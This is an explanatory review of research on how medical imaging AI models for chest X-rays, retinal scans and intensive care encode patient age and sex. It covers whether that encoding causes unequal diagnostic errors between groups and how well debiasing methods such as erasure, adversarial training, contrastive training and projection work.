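The performance lost by erasing a characteristic was best predicted by how strongly that characteristic was associated with the finding among the hospital's patients. Kim and colleagues measured this association with the odds ratio, which compares the odds of a finding in people with and without the characteristic. It explained about half of the variation in the loss across all 1,440 combinations. How well a probe could predict the characteristic explained almost none of the rest. The odds typically differed by about 9% for sex and about 26% for age, which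 fits the larger loss from erasing age. The ranking of the 24 characteristics was nearly the same in all six models, so it seems to reflect the patients more than the design of any model.

This kind of erasure removes only information that a weighted sum can find. Askari and Golnari applied LEACE to RAD-DINO's representations. LEACE is mathematically guaranteed to hide an attribute from any weighted sum on the data used to fit it. The AUC of an ordinary probe for sex fell from 0.998 to 0.683. It did not reach 0.5, possibly because they fitted LEACE on single images and then probed patient averages. A probe with one extra layer still reached 0.994. Sharma found the same for age in retinal photographs, where a slightly larger probe on RETFound's representations had an AUC of 0.722 before erasure and 0.721 after it.

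To allow for this, Kim and colleagues repeated their test for five characteristics with a form of erasure that also removes some non-linear information. The characteristics ranked in the same order, with sex and race at the bottom.

### Why age is harder to test than sex

When erasing sex costs nothing, the answer is fairly clear. When erasing age costs something, there are two quite different explanations.

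If a model detects an enlarged heart less well after its developers erase age, it may have been rating older-looking patients as more likely to be ill, in which case it would also tend to flag healthy old people. Or it may have been relying, appropriately, on the appearance of the heart and aorta. In the X-rays that MacPherson and colleagues generated, the aortic arch and heart widen as the artificial patient ages, and these changes are also signs of heart disease. If the model relied on these features, the direction that predicts age would overlap with the direction that predicts illness, so erasing the first would damage the second.

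Brown and colleagues avoided this problem by varying how much age information a model learned during training. They added a layer that predicts age to a model that detects effusion, and strengthened, switched off or reversed the feedback from that layer. Reversing the feedback pushes the backbone to encode less age information. They trained 125 models on each dataset and checked whether those with more age information also had more unequal errors.

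The comparison between datasets again shows that a probe reveals little about whether a disease model uses age. Brown and colleagues removed the age difference between patients with and without effusion in one version of the training data, and widened it to 11 years in another. They then selected models from both groups that encoded age about equally well, with age-prediction errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years. The error rates of the models trained on the balanced data changed by about 1.6% per decade of age, compared with about 47% for the other models.

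However, this method needs many training runs and full access to the training process. It also detects use of age only when that use makes errors unequal.

### Comparing patients of the same age

Sharma's study tests the two explanations. If a model uses age only because older patients in the data are more often ill, age should not help it in a group where the sick and the healthy are equally old. If ageing and the disease change the image in the same way, erasing age should still worsen the model's performance in that group.

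Sharma first erased age and sex from the representations of six foundation models, three for retinal photographs and three for chest X-rays. Sharma tested the retinal models on detecting glaucoma in two datasets, ODIR-5K and PAPILA, and the chest models on detecting cardiomegaly and effusion in the NIH data. The disease AUC fell in all 12 combinations of model, disease and dataset.

Sharma then paired each sick patient, where possible, with a healthy one whose age was within two years, retrained the disease layer on only these pairs, and erased the age and sex directions again. Erasing any two directions does a little damage, so Sharma also erased directions computed from randomly shuffled ages and sexes and counted only the damage beyond that. Because a single set of pairs could give a misleading result by chance, Sharma drew 20 sets.

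| Disease and dataset | AUC lost, all patients | Extra loss, matched on age | Extra loss, matched on age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma, PAPILA | 0.032–0.090 | none | not tested |
| Glaucoma, ODIR-5K | 0.008–0.022 | none to 0.008 | below 0.001 |
| Cardiomegaly, NIH | up to 0.026 | 0.002–0.008 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion, NIH | 0.013–0.022 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

The loss was largest in PAPILA, where the healthy volunteers were younger than the glaucoma patients, and it disappeared once the ages matched. In two rows of the table, a small loss remained after matching on age but disappeared when Sharma matched on sex too, so it had come from differences in the share of men and women rather than from shared biology. The disease layers still detected glaucoma in the matched PAPILA pairs, with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.80, while age and sex alone did no better than chance. The models had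 evidently learned something about glaucoma as well as age.

Sharma concludes that all 12 losses are best explained as shortcuts. This is more convincing for chest X-rays than for retinal photographs. To check that the test could detect shared biology, Sharma simulated it by shifting the representations of sick patients a quarter of a standard deviation towards older age. For cardiomegaly, the extra loss was then 0.010, far more than in the real data. For glaucoma in ODIR-5K, the same shift raised the loss among all patients from 0.022 to 0.081, but the extra loss after matching was only 0.004, below the 0.005 that Sharma regards as the smallest difference the test can resolve.

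The test misses so much because the retrained disease layer can recover most of the erased information from other, correlated numbers. The test could therefore miss a fairly large overlap between glaucoma and ageing. PAPILA also had only 79 pairs, too few to match on sex.

In Sharma's test, "shortcut" covers any use of an association between age or sex and the diagnosis in the data. In PAPILA, the choice of healthy volunteers exaggerates that association, and a model that relies on it would probably do worse in a clinic. In the NIH data, patients with cardiomegaly or effusion were about five years older than the others on average (51 against 46), and at least part of that difference presumably exists among patients in general. Brown and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for an effect of age that makes errors less equal without improving performance much.

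Sharma also describes a check for people who can see only a model's scores. Among healthy patients, glaucoma scores should have little correlation with age. The correlation was 0.26 to 0.30 in PAPILA, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 in ODIR-5K. The ten healthy PAPILA eyes with the highest scores belonged to people 15 years older than the ten with the lowest. Yet both groups had similar cup-to-disc ratios, which measure the hollow in the optic disc that grows in glaucoma.

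When Sharma further trained the last layers of RETFound on PAPILA, the AUC for glaucoma stayed at about 0.83, but the correlation between score and age in healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. On ODIR-5K, which is much larger and has a smaller age difference, the same training raised the AUC from 0.83 to 0.91 and the correlation only from 0.11 to 0.15. A hospital that adapts a foundation model to a small local dataset would not notice such a change from the AUC alone.

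### People who look older than they are

Research on the predicted-age gap, a person's predicted age minus their true age, gives separate evidence that ageing and illness leave similar marks. People whose predicted age is higher than their true age die earlier on average, so the network's errors partly reflect health.

The most recent large retinal study is *Deep learning aging marker from retinal images* by Trofimova, Böttger and colleagues (2026). They fine-tuned RETFound to predict age from photographs of 71,343 UK Biobank participants, and predicted each person's age with a version of the model that had not been trained on that person's data. The mean absolute error was 2.85 years. Like most such models, it overestimated the age of younger people and underestimated that of older people, because predictions near the average reduce the expected error. This made the gap between predicted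 and true age depend partly on true age, so they adjusted the gap until the two were unrelated.

A larger gap was associated with a higher risk of death from any cause, and of heart disease, stroke, dementia and cancer, after adjustment for smoking, blood pressure and other known risks. For each standard deviation of the gap, roughly four years, the risks were 3% to 20% higher, depending on the outcome. The review *Functional, molecular, and digital measurements of biological age* (2026) cites a similar figure from an earlier model, a death rate 2% higher for each year the retina looks older than the person is, with an uncertainty range from no effect to 3%.

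For chest X-rays, MacPherson and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people whose age a network overestimated were more likely to die, including from heart disease. *Deep learning-derived biological age from preoperative chest radiographs predicts mortality* reports the newest result, from the heart patients in Munich. Of those whose X-rays looked more than ten years older than they were, 17.3% had major complications after the procedure, compared with 9.2% of the others. The predicted age also ranked patients by their risk of dying within 30 days better than EuroSCORE II, the usual European risk score for heart surgery. Its AUC was 0.952, compared with 0.745 for EuroSCORE II, in patients who received a new aortic valve through a catheter, and 0.874 compared with 0.785 in the rest.

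These figures are based on only 19 deaths, seven of them in the catheter group. The advantage over the patients' true age was not statistically significant in either group. The model had also been adjusted to predict death, so its success is weaker evidence about ageing than the retinal results are.

The predicted-age gap makes shared biology more plausible in general, but it does not contradict Sharma's results. The gap is only weakly linked to individual health measures. In the retinal study, a gap one standard deviation larger was associated with a difference of at most 0.09 standard deviations in measures such as blood pressure and blood sugar. Overlaps of that size may well be too small for the matched test to detect.

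### Whether the age errors differ between groups

If doctors are to read the gap between predicted and actual age as a sign of poor health, a gap of a given size should mean the same thing for everyone. This nearly holds for women and men in UK Biobank, where separate models for each sex had errors of 2.92 years for women and 2.96 for men. On 4,757 people from a study in Rotterdam, the errors differed more, at 3.07 years for women and 3.61 for men.

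Trofimova and colleagues report that this difference is not significant either. That is hard to accept, because with more than 2,000 people of each sex, a half-year difference is several times what chance would normally produce. The likely cause is that the model trained on men underestimated age in Rotterdam by 2.5 years on average. The model trained on women had an error of 3.19 years on Rotterdam's men, which was lower than the error of the model trained on men.

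Men's retinas also looked slightly younger than women's, by 0.28 years in UK Biobank and 0.37 in Rotterdam, although men die earlier. Adjusting for height, which is related to eye size, removed part of the difference. The retinal age gap (predicted minus actual age) was 0.60 years larger in women after the menopause than in women before it, and men were in between. These differences are small compared with the variation between individuals, but a single cut-off for "looks too old" would flag somewhat more women than men.

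Ethnicity may matter too. *Assessment of demographic bias in retinal age prediction machine learning models* (Nielsen, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) examined models that use fundus photographs, OCT scans or both. Sharma cites it as evidence that errors differ by sex and ethnic group.

In chest X-rays, the clearest differences are between age groups. The error of MacPherson and colleagues' model grew with age, and they suspect this is because older patients have more abnormalities. In Munich, the catheter patients were 80 on average and looked 5.9 years too young, while the other patients were 65 and looked 2.2 years too old. The model probably pulled its guesses towards the average, since the frailer catheter patients are unlikely to have been ageing more slowly. Without a correction like the one for the retina, a gap of zero between predicted and actual age would therefore be a bad sign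 in an 80-year-old and a good one in a 60-year-old.

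## When encoded age and sex lead to unequal errors

Suppose a disease affects 30% of a hospital's older patients and 10% of its younger ones. An X-ray feature appears in 81% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, whatever their age, so finding it multiplies the odds of disease by 2.7. For an older patient, the odds rise from 0.43 (30 to 70) to 1.16, a probability of about 54%. For a younger patient, they rise from 0.11 (10 to 90) to 0.30, or about 23%. Software that flags everyone above 50% would flag the older patient and miss the younger one, although both X-rays show the feature.

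Both probabilities are right for this hospital, and a doctor who knew how common the disease was at each age would reason the same way. The errors are still very unequal. The software misses 19% of sick older patients and every sick younger patient, and it wrongly flags 30% of healthy older patients and no healthy younger ones. So a fairness gap does not show that a model's probabilities are wrong. The gap also depends on the cut-off. Among patients without the feature, the probability is about 10% for older patients and 3% for younger ones. With a cut-off of 20%, the software would flag exactly the patients who have the feature, and both ages would have the same error rates.

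Now suppose a clinic where the disease affects 20% of both age groups starts using the model. Anyone there with the feature has a 40% chance of disease, but a model that works out age from the X-ray still predicts 54% for the older patient and 23% for the younger one. With a cut-off of 30%, it flags only the older patient when it should flag both, because it uses age as a shortcut. The same thing happens if the age difference in the training data was misleading from the start, as with the younger healthy volunteers in PAPILA.

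A model can make this mistake only if the image reveals age. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) explains this by splitting the prediction into one part per group:

p(disease | image) = p(disease | image, older) × p(older | image) + p(disease | image, younger) × p(younger | image).

The formula gives 54% if the image clearly shows that the patient is older and 23% if it clearly shows that the patient is younger. If the feature itself is the only clue to age, the model has to average the two. The feature appears in 45% of older patients and 35% of younger ones, so with equally large groups the weights are 56% and 44%, and the average is 40% for everyone.

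The *Primer* measured how easily classifiers could tell groups apart in eleven combinations of dataset and attribute, with AUCs from 0.64 to 0.99. Age was easy to predict from every type of image, while sex was especially hard to predict from fundus photographs. Models therefore have more opportunity to treat patients differently by age than by sex, at least in retinal datasets of this size.

### Stronger encoding goes with larger gaps

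Yang, Zhang and colleagues at MIT trained networks on chest X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs for *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), the journal version of their 2023 paper. The four X-ray tasks were predicting pleural effusion, pneumothorax, cardiomegaly and "No Finding". The results described here come from ordinary training, which reduces the average error over all patients, regardless of group.

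On MIMIC-CXR, the gaps between age groups reached 30 percentage points, between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. For cardiomegaly, the false negative rates of these two groups differed by about 20 points. On ODIR, the retinal dataset, the false negative rate for retinopathy differed by 43 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 60 to 80, but by only 3 points between women and men. In skin images, the gaps were below 2 points.

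The 43-point figure is probably imprecise, because the test set held only 15% of ODIR's images (about 6,800 in total), and few of those can have come from young patients with retinopathy.

According to *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, an earlier study by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that X-ray models more often misclassified sick patients as healthy if they were young or female. The worked example predicts the same pattern for age.

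Yang and colleagues then asked whether models that encode more about age or sex also have larger fairness gaps. For each task they trained a set of networks with different training settings and random starting points, and left out those with an AUC below 0.7. They measured encoding with a probe. The correlation between encoding and the fairness gap was 0.82 for age and "No Finding", 0.81 for age and cardiomegaly, and 0.59 for sex and pneumothorax. Differences in encoding therefore account for about two thirds of the variation in the gap at a correlation of 0.82, and about a third at 0.59. Judging by the published p-values, each correlation comes from roughly 25 to 35 networks.

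These correlations do not prove that the encoding caused the gaps. The networks differed in their learning rate and in the penalty on large weights, which affect everything a network learns. A network may both predict age better and follow the differences in disease rates between age groups more closely because it learns more from its training data. The gaps could also come from a feature linked to both age and disease, such as the width of the heart, and the age information would then be a by-product.

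The paper's abstract says the study confirms that medical imaging AI uses demographic shortcuts. Anne Trafton writes more cautiously in MIT News that the models "may be using" them, which fits the evidence better.

Kim and colleagues found that how well a probe predicts a characteristic is a poor guide to how much a model depends on it. This finding and the MIT study's can both be true because Kim and colleagues compared different characteristics, such as sex and heart failure, within the same models, whereas Yang and colleagues compared different models on the same characteristic.

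### Turning age information up and down

An experiment can provide stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers change how much age information the model encodes. Brown and colleagues did this by strengthening or reversing the feedback from an added age layer, as described earlier, in a method they call ShorT, for shortcut testing.

Brown and colleagues first trained ordinary models on the NIH X-rays to detect effusion, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) or any abnormality. Probes on these models predicted age with an average error of 11.3 to 11.9 years. Always guessing the mean age gave an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained only to predict age gave 6.4. The disease models therefore encoded some age information, but far less than the X-rays contain. Brown and colleagues then trained models with stronger or reversed feedback, and the age errors of these models covered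 most of the range between 6.4 and 13.6 years.

Because age is continuous, Brown and colleagues fitted curves showing how error rates change with age, one for the true positive rate and one for the false positive rate, instead of comparing two age groups. They averaged the steepness of the two curves, ignoring direction, and called the result "separation". A value of 0 means that neither rate steadily rises or falls with age. The ordinary models scored between 0.01 and 0.02, which they translate into a difference in performance of 11% to 22% per decade of age.

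These percentages are changes in odds, so the rates themselves change by less. The 47% increase per decade of age in the most biased data would raise a true positive rate of 80% to 85% and a false positive rate of 20% to 27%. The difference is still serious over four or five decades.

They used the original NIH data and the two altered versions mentioned earlier, a biased one with a wider age difference and a balanced one with almost none. They made both altered versions by dropping selected patients.

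| Training data | Age difference between patients with and without effusion | Average AUC for effusion | Correlation between age error and separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | −0.22 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.901 | −0.67 |
| Balanced | about 0 | 0.883 | 0.12 (not significant) |

The correlations are negative because a larger age error means less age information. In the biased data, models that encoded more about age had clearly more unequal errors. In the balanced data, adding age information made no difference to fairness. Networks learned more about age when it was useful. Without feedback from the age layer, the age error was 9.2 years for models trained on the biased data and 11.8 years for models trained on the original data.

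The evidence of a shortcut is weaker for the original data. The correlation of −0.22 is statistically significant, but age information accounts for only about 5% of the differences in separation across the models. Removing age information made errors slightly more equal but lowered the overall AUC. Whether this counts as a shortcut in Brown and colleagues' narrower sense depends on how much performance a hospital is willing to give up.

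Brown and colleagues also found a large gap that was not due to a shortcut. A model that sorted photographs of skin conditions did much worse at recognising acne in older patients. This gap did not change systematically when they varied the age information, although two facts had made a shortcut seem likely: the model encoded age well, and people with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than the other patients. They report a difference of up to 53% per decade, apparently counted as a fall. Counted as a rise, like the 47% for the biased X-rays, it would be more than 100%.

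Brown and colleagues acknowledge several limits of ShorT. It shows whether age information affects fairness in a particular training set-up, but not how large the effect is. It works only if researchers can vary the age information widely, and small groups make the fairness measure unreliable. Finding a shortcut does not rule out other causes of the same gap.

Askari and Golnari tried a different intervention on CheXpert, erasing sex, race and age from the representations of foundation models. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* reports that this reduced the age gaps in underdiagnosis, the rate at which a model calls sick patients healthy. The result supports the idea that part of the gap depends on demographic information. But they erased all three attributes together, so it does not show that age alone was responsible, and the erased directions may also have contained signs of disease.

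### Other causes of unequal errors

If age or sex information explains only part of a gap, the main candidates for the rest are differences in how common the disease is, too few examples of one group, differences in how the disease looks from person to person, and wrong labels.

**Different prevalence.** The worked example shows that a shared cut-off can produce a gap when a disease is more common in one group. Yang and colleagues tested how much this explains the gaps they found by rebalancing the test set so that every combination of age and race had the same size and disease rate. The age gap for cardiomegaly shrank, but significant gaps remained for some tasks. Prevalence may still have caused some of the remaining gaps, because rebalancing the test set does not change what a model learned from unbalanced training data.

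When the cut-off is the problem, a group typically has both fewer missed cases and more false alarms. Yang and colleagues found that larger gaps in underdiagnosis usually went with larger gaps in overdiagnosis. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports an extreme case from one dataset, where a model correctly flagged 92% of patients over 65 who had the condition but correctly cleared only 10% of those who did not. The AUC in this group was 0.61, so the model was also poor at telling older patients with the condition from those without it, which moving the cut-off would not have fixed.

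*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* adds a reason not to attribute every gap to what a network has learned about patients. False positive rates also differed between racial groups in models built on a network with random, untrained weights. Training only the prediction layers on top of it was apparently enough to produce the gap.

**Too few examples.** Networks usually do worse on kinds of patients that are rare in their training data. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) reports that two chest X-ray models performed about 5% worse in the two youngest age groups, which were also the smallest. The numbers of women and men were about equal, and performance was about 2% better in women.

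The 5% may have another cause. The study used the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects the share of flagged patients who are really sick, and that share falls when a disease is rare. In the worked example, the feature works equally well at both ages, but 54% of older patients with it are sick, compared with 23% of younger ones. Young people have fewer findings on their X-rays, so a model would score lower on them by this measure even if it had seen as many young patients as old ones.

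The evidence on sex is mixed. *CheXbreak* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2020 study by Larrazabal and colleagues as finding that networks generally did worse on whichever sex was rarer in the training data. Chen and colleagues looked for this effect in ten of the best models from a public CheXpert competition, using 700 imaging studies that radiologists had labelled by hand. CheXpert is 59% male, but a patient's sex did not predict the errors of any model on any of five findings. Age predicted errors in 24 of the 50 combinations of model and finding, far more than the two or three expected by chance. For cardiomegaly, the odds of an error rose by about 1.8% per year of age on average, or roughly 20% per decade. These averages were very uncertain, and Chen and colleagues did not claim a general trend.

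Adding patients from a group does not always help in a simple way. Jimenez-del-Toro, Ozbulak and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Demographic Composition and Supervision Budgets*, adapted a chest X-ray foundation model to detect cardiomegaly in PadChest, a Spanish dataset. They trained it on the same number of images each time, taken from patients under 60, patients 60 or over, or a mixture. Cardiomegaly affects 6.2% of the older patients and 0.9% of the younger ones.

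They scored the models by average precision, which is closely related to the precision-recall measure above, on the same mixed test set. With 100 training images of sick patients, the model trained on older patients scored about 0.64, the one trained on younger patients 0.60 and the one trained on both 0.54. With 500, the scores were about 0.66, 0.67 and 0.65, and neither single-age model differed significantly from the mixed one. The mixed model may have done worse with 100 images because they were too few to learn what an enlarged heart looks like at every age. But each figure seems to come from a single training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

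Small groups also make gaps look larger in testing. Even if a model is equally good for every group, its best and worst group results will differ by chance, and this difference tends to be larger when groups have fewer patients.

Some conditions look different in men and women. Brown and colleagues give the example of hereditary hair loss. Age can also affect how disease appears, because older patients often have several conditions at once and one may hide another on an X-ray. To test whether this explained their age effect, Chen and colleagues added the number of other findings to the analysis. The number did not predict errors for any model, so they rejected the explanation. A count is a crude measure, though, because a pacemaker wire and a large effusion hide different things.

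Differences in appearance may matter more than age or sex. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) used an automated search to find groups of patients on whom a cardiomegaly model did unusually well or badly. The model detected between 10% and 98% of sick patients in these groups, compared with 39% to 60% in groups defined by recorded attributes. The AUC ranged from 0.67 to 0.89, compared with 0.82 to 0.88. Differences in prevalence could not fully explain these gaps. An automated search will find more extreme groups than a fixed list of attributes, but the results show that a model can have similar error rates for men and women and still fail badly for some patients.

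If doctors miss a disease more often in one group, a model trained on labels from their reports learns to do the same, and a test set with the same mistakes won't reveal the problem. Chen and colleagues suggest that label errors may explain why their results for sex differed from those of Larrazabal's earlier study, which used labels that software had extracted from reports. Those labels may have been less accurate for one sex than for the other.

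*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) examined this possibility for chest X-rays. Its model's representations predicted sex with an AUC of 0.93 and age with an AUC of 0.82, and the model's performance differed more by age than by sex. Radiologists disagreed about 9.3% of the men and 8.8% of the younger patients. The rates for the other groups were similar, and the largest difference was between age groups. The study concludes that label errors are probably not a major cause of the performance gaps. But with about 200 patients in a group, a difference of five percentage points could easily go unnoticed. Radiologists can also agree and be wrong, for example if they all tend to overlook a disease in young women.

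Encoding can change how wrong labels affect a network. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) deliberately mislabelled one group in a set of mammograms and trained a network to classify breast density. What the network learned depended on the group's size and on how easily it could tell the group apart from the others. This makes sense, because a network that can recognise the group can learn a separate, wrong rule for it. The results for the groups also differed notably depending on whether the labels in the data used to set the cut-off were correct.

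### Gaps in eye-disease models

Research on retinal models has mostly measured gaps between groups without looking for their cause. The largest recent comparison uses OCT scans instead of colour photographs. In *OphMAE*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a foundation model on scans from the University of Florida and tested it on 17 tasks with 8,191 other patients. They compared false positive rates between groups because the model is meant for screening.

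Age made the largest difference. In several tasks, the false positive rate was more than 1.5 times as high in people aged 75 or over as in those aged 45 to 64. It was more than four times as high for glaucoma, age-related macular degeneration and posterior vitreous detachment, in which the gel inside the eye pulls away from the retina. Differences between the sexes were generally smaller, and women had fewer false positives than men in most tasks.

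Chang and colleagues point out that all three conditions become much more common with age, which would raise older people's scores, as in the worked example. They add that other changes in ageing eyes may make the scans harder to interpret. A third explanation is that some of the apparent false positives were real cases. The diagnoses came from health records, and doctors may not record a vitreous detachment that causes no trouble. A model that detected it would then be counted as wrong, most often in older people. The study did not test which explanation is right.

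Glaucoma models show a similar pattern. *GlaucomaMarker* (2026) scored three models using an adjusted AUC, which falls when results differ between groups. All three had a lower adjusted AUC for age (0.62 to 0.72) than for gender or race. But the groups' uncertainty ranges overlapped within each model, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Error rates do not always differ widely by sex or age. *Design and Validation of a Responsible Artificial Intelligence-based System* (2025) describes software that decides which patients with diabetes should see an eye specialist. In its two evaluations, error rates for men and women differed by at most 4.7 percentage points. Most differences between patients under 60 and those 60 or older were just as small, though one reached 14.9 points.

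None of these three studies tests whether the gaps depend on encoded age. The MIT study comes closer because it measured both encoding and gaps on ODIR, but it reports correlations only for chest X-rays. Sharma found that glaucoma scores rise with age in healthy eyes, which is the most direct evidence that a retinal model's use of age could lead to unequal false alarm rates.

### Gaps in intensive-care models

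There is even less evidence for ICU models, and it suggests smaller differences between the sexes. In *Monitoring fairness in machine learning models that predict patient mortality* (2021), van Schaik, Liu and colleagues examined a model that predicts death from eICU data so that hospitals can compare their results with expected ones. With a cut-off of 5%, it flagged 85.3% of the women who died and 85.7% of the men who died. The false positive rates for women and men also differed by no more than half a percentage point.

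The differences between diagnoses were much larger. The AUC was 0.82 for patients admitted after a cardiac arrest and 0.96 for those with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood that usually responds well to insulin. The analysis did not cover age.

The same study shows how record-keeping can cause unequal errors. Staff cannot properly score the consciousness of a heavily sedated patient on the Glasgow Coma Scale. Some units leave the score out, while others enter 3, the value for a deep coma. An older model wrongly predicted death for 36% of the survivors in units that often recorded a 3, compared with 15% in units that rarely did. The newer model, designed to cope with this problem, had rates of 18% and 10%. If sedation or charting habits differed between younger and older patients, this kind of error could look like age bias.

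In *Unmasking Societal Biases in Respiratory Support for ICU Patients*, Moukheiber, Moukheiber and colleagues (2025) used MIMIC-IV to predict whether a patient would need a ventilator for more than 14 days and whether a patient taken off one would manage without it for a week. The results favoured women and younger patients in the first task, but men and older patients in the second.

A fixed bias in the representation would not easily explain such a reversal, since the patients came from the same hospital and the models had the same design. The relationship between age and the outcome probably differs between the tasks. Chance may also play a part, because the test sets had only about 990 and 470 patients. Moukheiber and colleagues gave their networks each patient's age and sex directly, so the gaps they found cannot show what happens when a model has to infer age or sex itself, as Liao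 and Voldman's networks did.

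## Removing sex and age from models

Some debiasing methods try to make sex or age impossible to predict from a model's representation, while others only try to make the model's errors more equal across groups. A method can achieve either aim without the other.

### What each method changes

In rebalancing, developers show the network every group equally often, usually by repeating images from the smaller groups, so that it cannot get a good average result while performing poorly on them. The images still contain the same information about sex and age.

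Adversarial training changes what the backbone learns by adding a second network, the adversary, that predicts the patient's sex from the backbone's representation. The feedback that improves the adversary is reversed before it reaches the backbone, so the backbone changes in ways that make sex harder to predict. Feedback from the disease layer keeps the representation useful for diagnosis. Brown and colleagues used this reversed feedback to vary age information. However, the backbone is trained against only one adversary, so a stronger probe trained later may still predict sex from the representation.

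Contrastive training teaches a network which images to represent similarly. In *Improving Fairness of Automated Chest X-ray Diagnosis by Contrastive Learning*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) trained the backbone to give similar representations to patients from different groups with the same diagnosis, and different representations to patients from the same group with different diagnoses. For example, training makes the representation of a man with COVID-19 more like that of a woman with COVID-19 and less like that of a man without it. The researchers then replaced the last layer and briefly trained the network to diagnose.

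They compared this method with rebalancing and adversarial training on MIDRC, a US collection of 77,887 X-rays with COVID-19 test results, and on the NIH data, where the task was to detect any abnormality. They scored each group by the probability that the model ranks a random sick member of the group above a random healthy patient from the whole dataset. The gap is the highest group's score minus the lowest group's.

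| Training method | Sex gap, MIDRC | Age gap, MIDRC | Sex gap, NIH | Age gap, NIH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.012 | 0.100 | 0.009 | 0.052 |
| Rebalanced | 0.011 | 0.101 | 0.014 | 0.047 |
| Adversarial | 0.028 | 0.076 | 0.027 | 0.053 |
| Contrastive, ignoring groups | 0.018 | 0.067 | 0.014 | 0.049 |
| Contrastive, pairing across groups | 0.004 | 0.068 | 0.005 | 0.043 |

The age groups are split at 75 in MIDRC and at 60 in the NIH data. (The paper's abstract gives the ordinary model's gaps as those of the new method. The figures here come from its detailed results.)

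Rebalancing by sex had little imbalance to correct, because both datasets were already close to half men and half women. Adversarial training more than doubled the sex gap on both datasets and clearly helped only with age on MIDRC. Pairing across groups gave the smallest gap in three of the four columns. For age on MIDRC, contrastive training that ignored the groups did just as well, so the pairing probably did not cause the improvement there.

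Pairing across groups narrowed the gaps mostly by lowering the better-off group's score, which researchers call levelling down. On MIDRC, the score for men fell from 0.822 to 0.809 and the score for women from 0.810 to 0.808. On the NIH data, the score for patients under 60 fell from 0.747 to 0.737, while the score for older patients stayed at 0.694. MIDRC patients aged 75 or over did gain, from 0.729 to 0.741, but younger patients lost more, from 0.829 to 0.809.

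Contrastive training to close the sex gap made the MIDRC model's ranking performance more equal between the sexes but its false alarm rates less equal. With ordinary training, the model wrongly flagged 29.1% of healthy women and 28.4% of healthy men. After contrastive training, it wrongly flagged 32.8% of healthy women and still 28.4% of healthy men.

Projection, like the erasure described earlier, changes the finished representation without changing how the model is trained. In *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings*, Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues (2023) fitted a linear formula to predict each number in the representation from the patient's recorded age, sex and race, then subtracted its predictions. They applied this to three chest X-ray models. On MIMIC-CXR representations from Google's chest X-ray foundation model, a probe's AUC for sex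 fell from 0.979 to 0.507, and its average error for age rose from 8.0 to 11.0 years.

Diagnostic performance changed little. The average AUC over 14 labels fell from 0.789 to 0.778 for the Google model, a relative drop of 1.4%. In the other combinations of model and dataset, the change ranged from almost nothing to a gain of 1.8%. Performance on the label "No Finding" fell in all five combinations, by 1.1% to 4.0%. This fits the disease model of Glocker and colleagues, in which young patients clustered on the "no finding" side.

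Weber and colleagues also report that age, sex and race had no linear effect on the model's predictions after projection. Before projection, the Google model's predicted odds of effusion were 52% higher for every ten years of age. The projection mathematically guarantees a linear effect of exactly zero, so this result is not evidence of fairness. Differences in AUC between groups generally narrowed but did not disappear, and the published comparison covers race and sex but not age.

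The method removes only linear information, and Askari and Golnari's larger probe still predicted sex almost perfectly after a similar erasure. Because the formula is refitted to new data, the method also needs the recorded age, sex and race of every new patient, and preferably at least ten patients per attribute at a time. When a hospital does not have this information, Weber and colleagues suggest correcting the weights of the disease layer instead.

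In *FairEnc*, Elhabebe, El-Baz and Liu (2026) combined several of these methods to train a glaucoma model on retinal images paired with clinical notes, which often begin with a phrase such as "81-year-old white, non-Hispanic male". A language model rewrote each note once without such details and five times with random ones, and contrastive training taught the text encoder to treat all versions as the same note. For the images, they used adversaries and a penalty on the statistical link between the image features and the patient's group. They report smaller gaps with strong diagnostic performance, also on a second dataset. They targeted race, gender, ethnicity and language, so the study did not test removing age from retinal images, where the largest gaps have been.

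### The same fix at a new hospital

Lin and colleagues mostly tested their models on patients like those in the training data. Yang and colleagues at MIT studied how models perform on other kinds of patients. They trained 3,456 chest X-ray models on MIMIC-CXR, one for each combination of four findings, four attributes (age, sex, race, and sex combined with race), six training methods, 12 settings and three random starts. Besides ordinary training, the methods included rebalancing, GroupDRO, which gives extra weight to whichever group the model currently performs worst on, and two adversarial methods.

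On new patients from the Boston hospital, the best models debiased with GroupDRO or adversarial methods closed the 20-point age gap in missed cardiomegaly with a similar AUC. The same pattern held for retinal photographs, and for skin images, where the gaps were small to begin with.

For "No Finding", models with smaller fairness gaps had larger differences in calibration between groups, with a correlation of −0.85 for age and −0.73 for sex. A model is calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 30% probability of disease, about 30% have it. The fairer models also had lower average precision and F1, two measures of how well the flagged patients match those who truly have the label.

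The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from five other datasets, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Models that ranked patients well in Boston also did so elsewhere, but fairness carried over much less reliably. Among the 16 combinations of finding and attribute, the correlation between a model's fairness gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere was weakly positive in three and negative in five, meaning that in those five, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation ranged from −0.50 for pneumothorax and sex combined with race to 0.98 for effusion and age.

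When a model is moved to a new hospital, a new gap between groups appears if its error rate rises more for one group than for the other. Yang and colleagues calculate the gap at the new hospital as the old gap plus the change in one group's error rate minus the change in the other's. In their example, a model trained on Stanford X-rays called sick women and sick men healthy equally often. In Boston, that error rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of about 3 points. The model had no gap at Stanford, so closing one there could not have prevented the gap in Boston.

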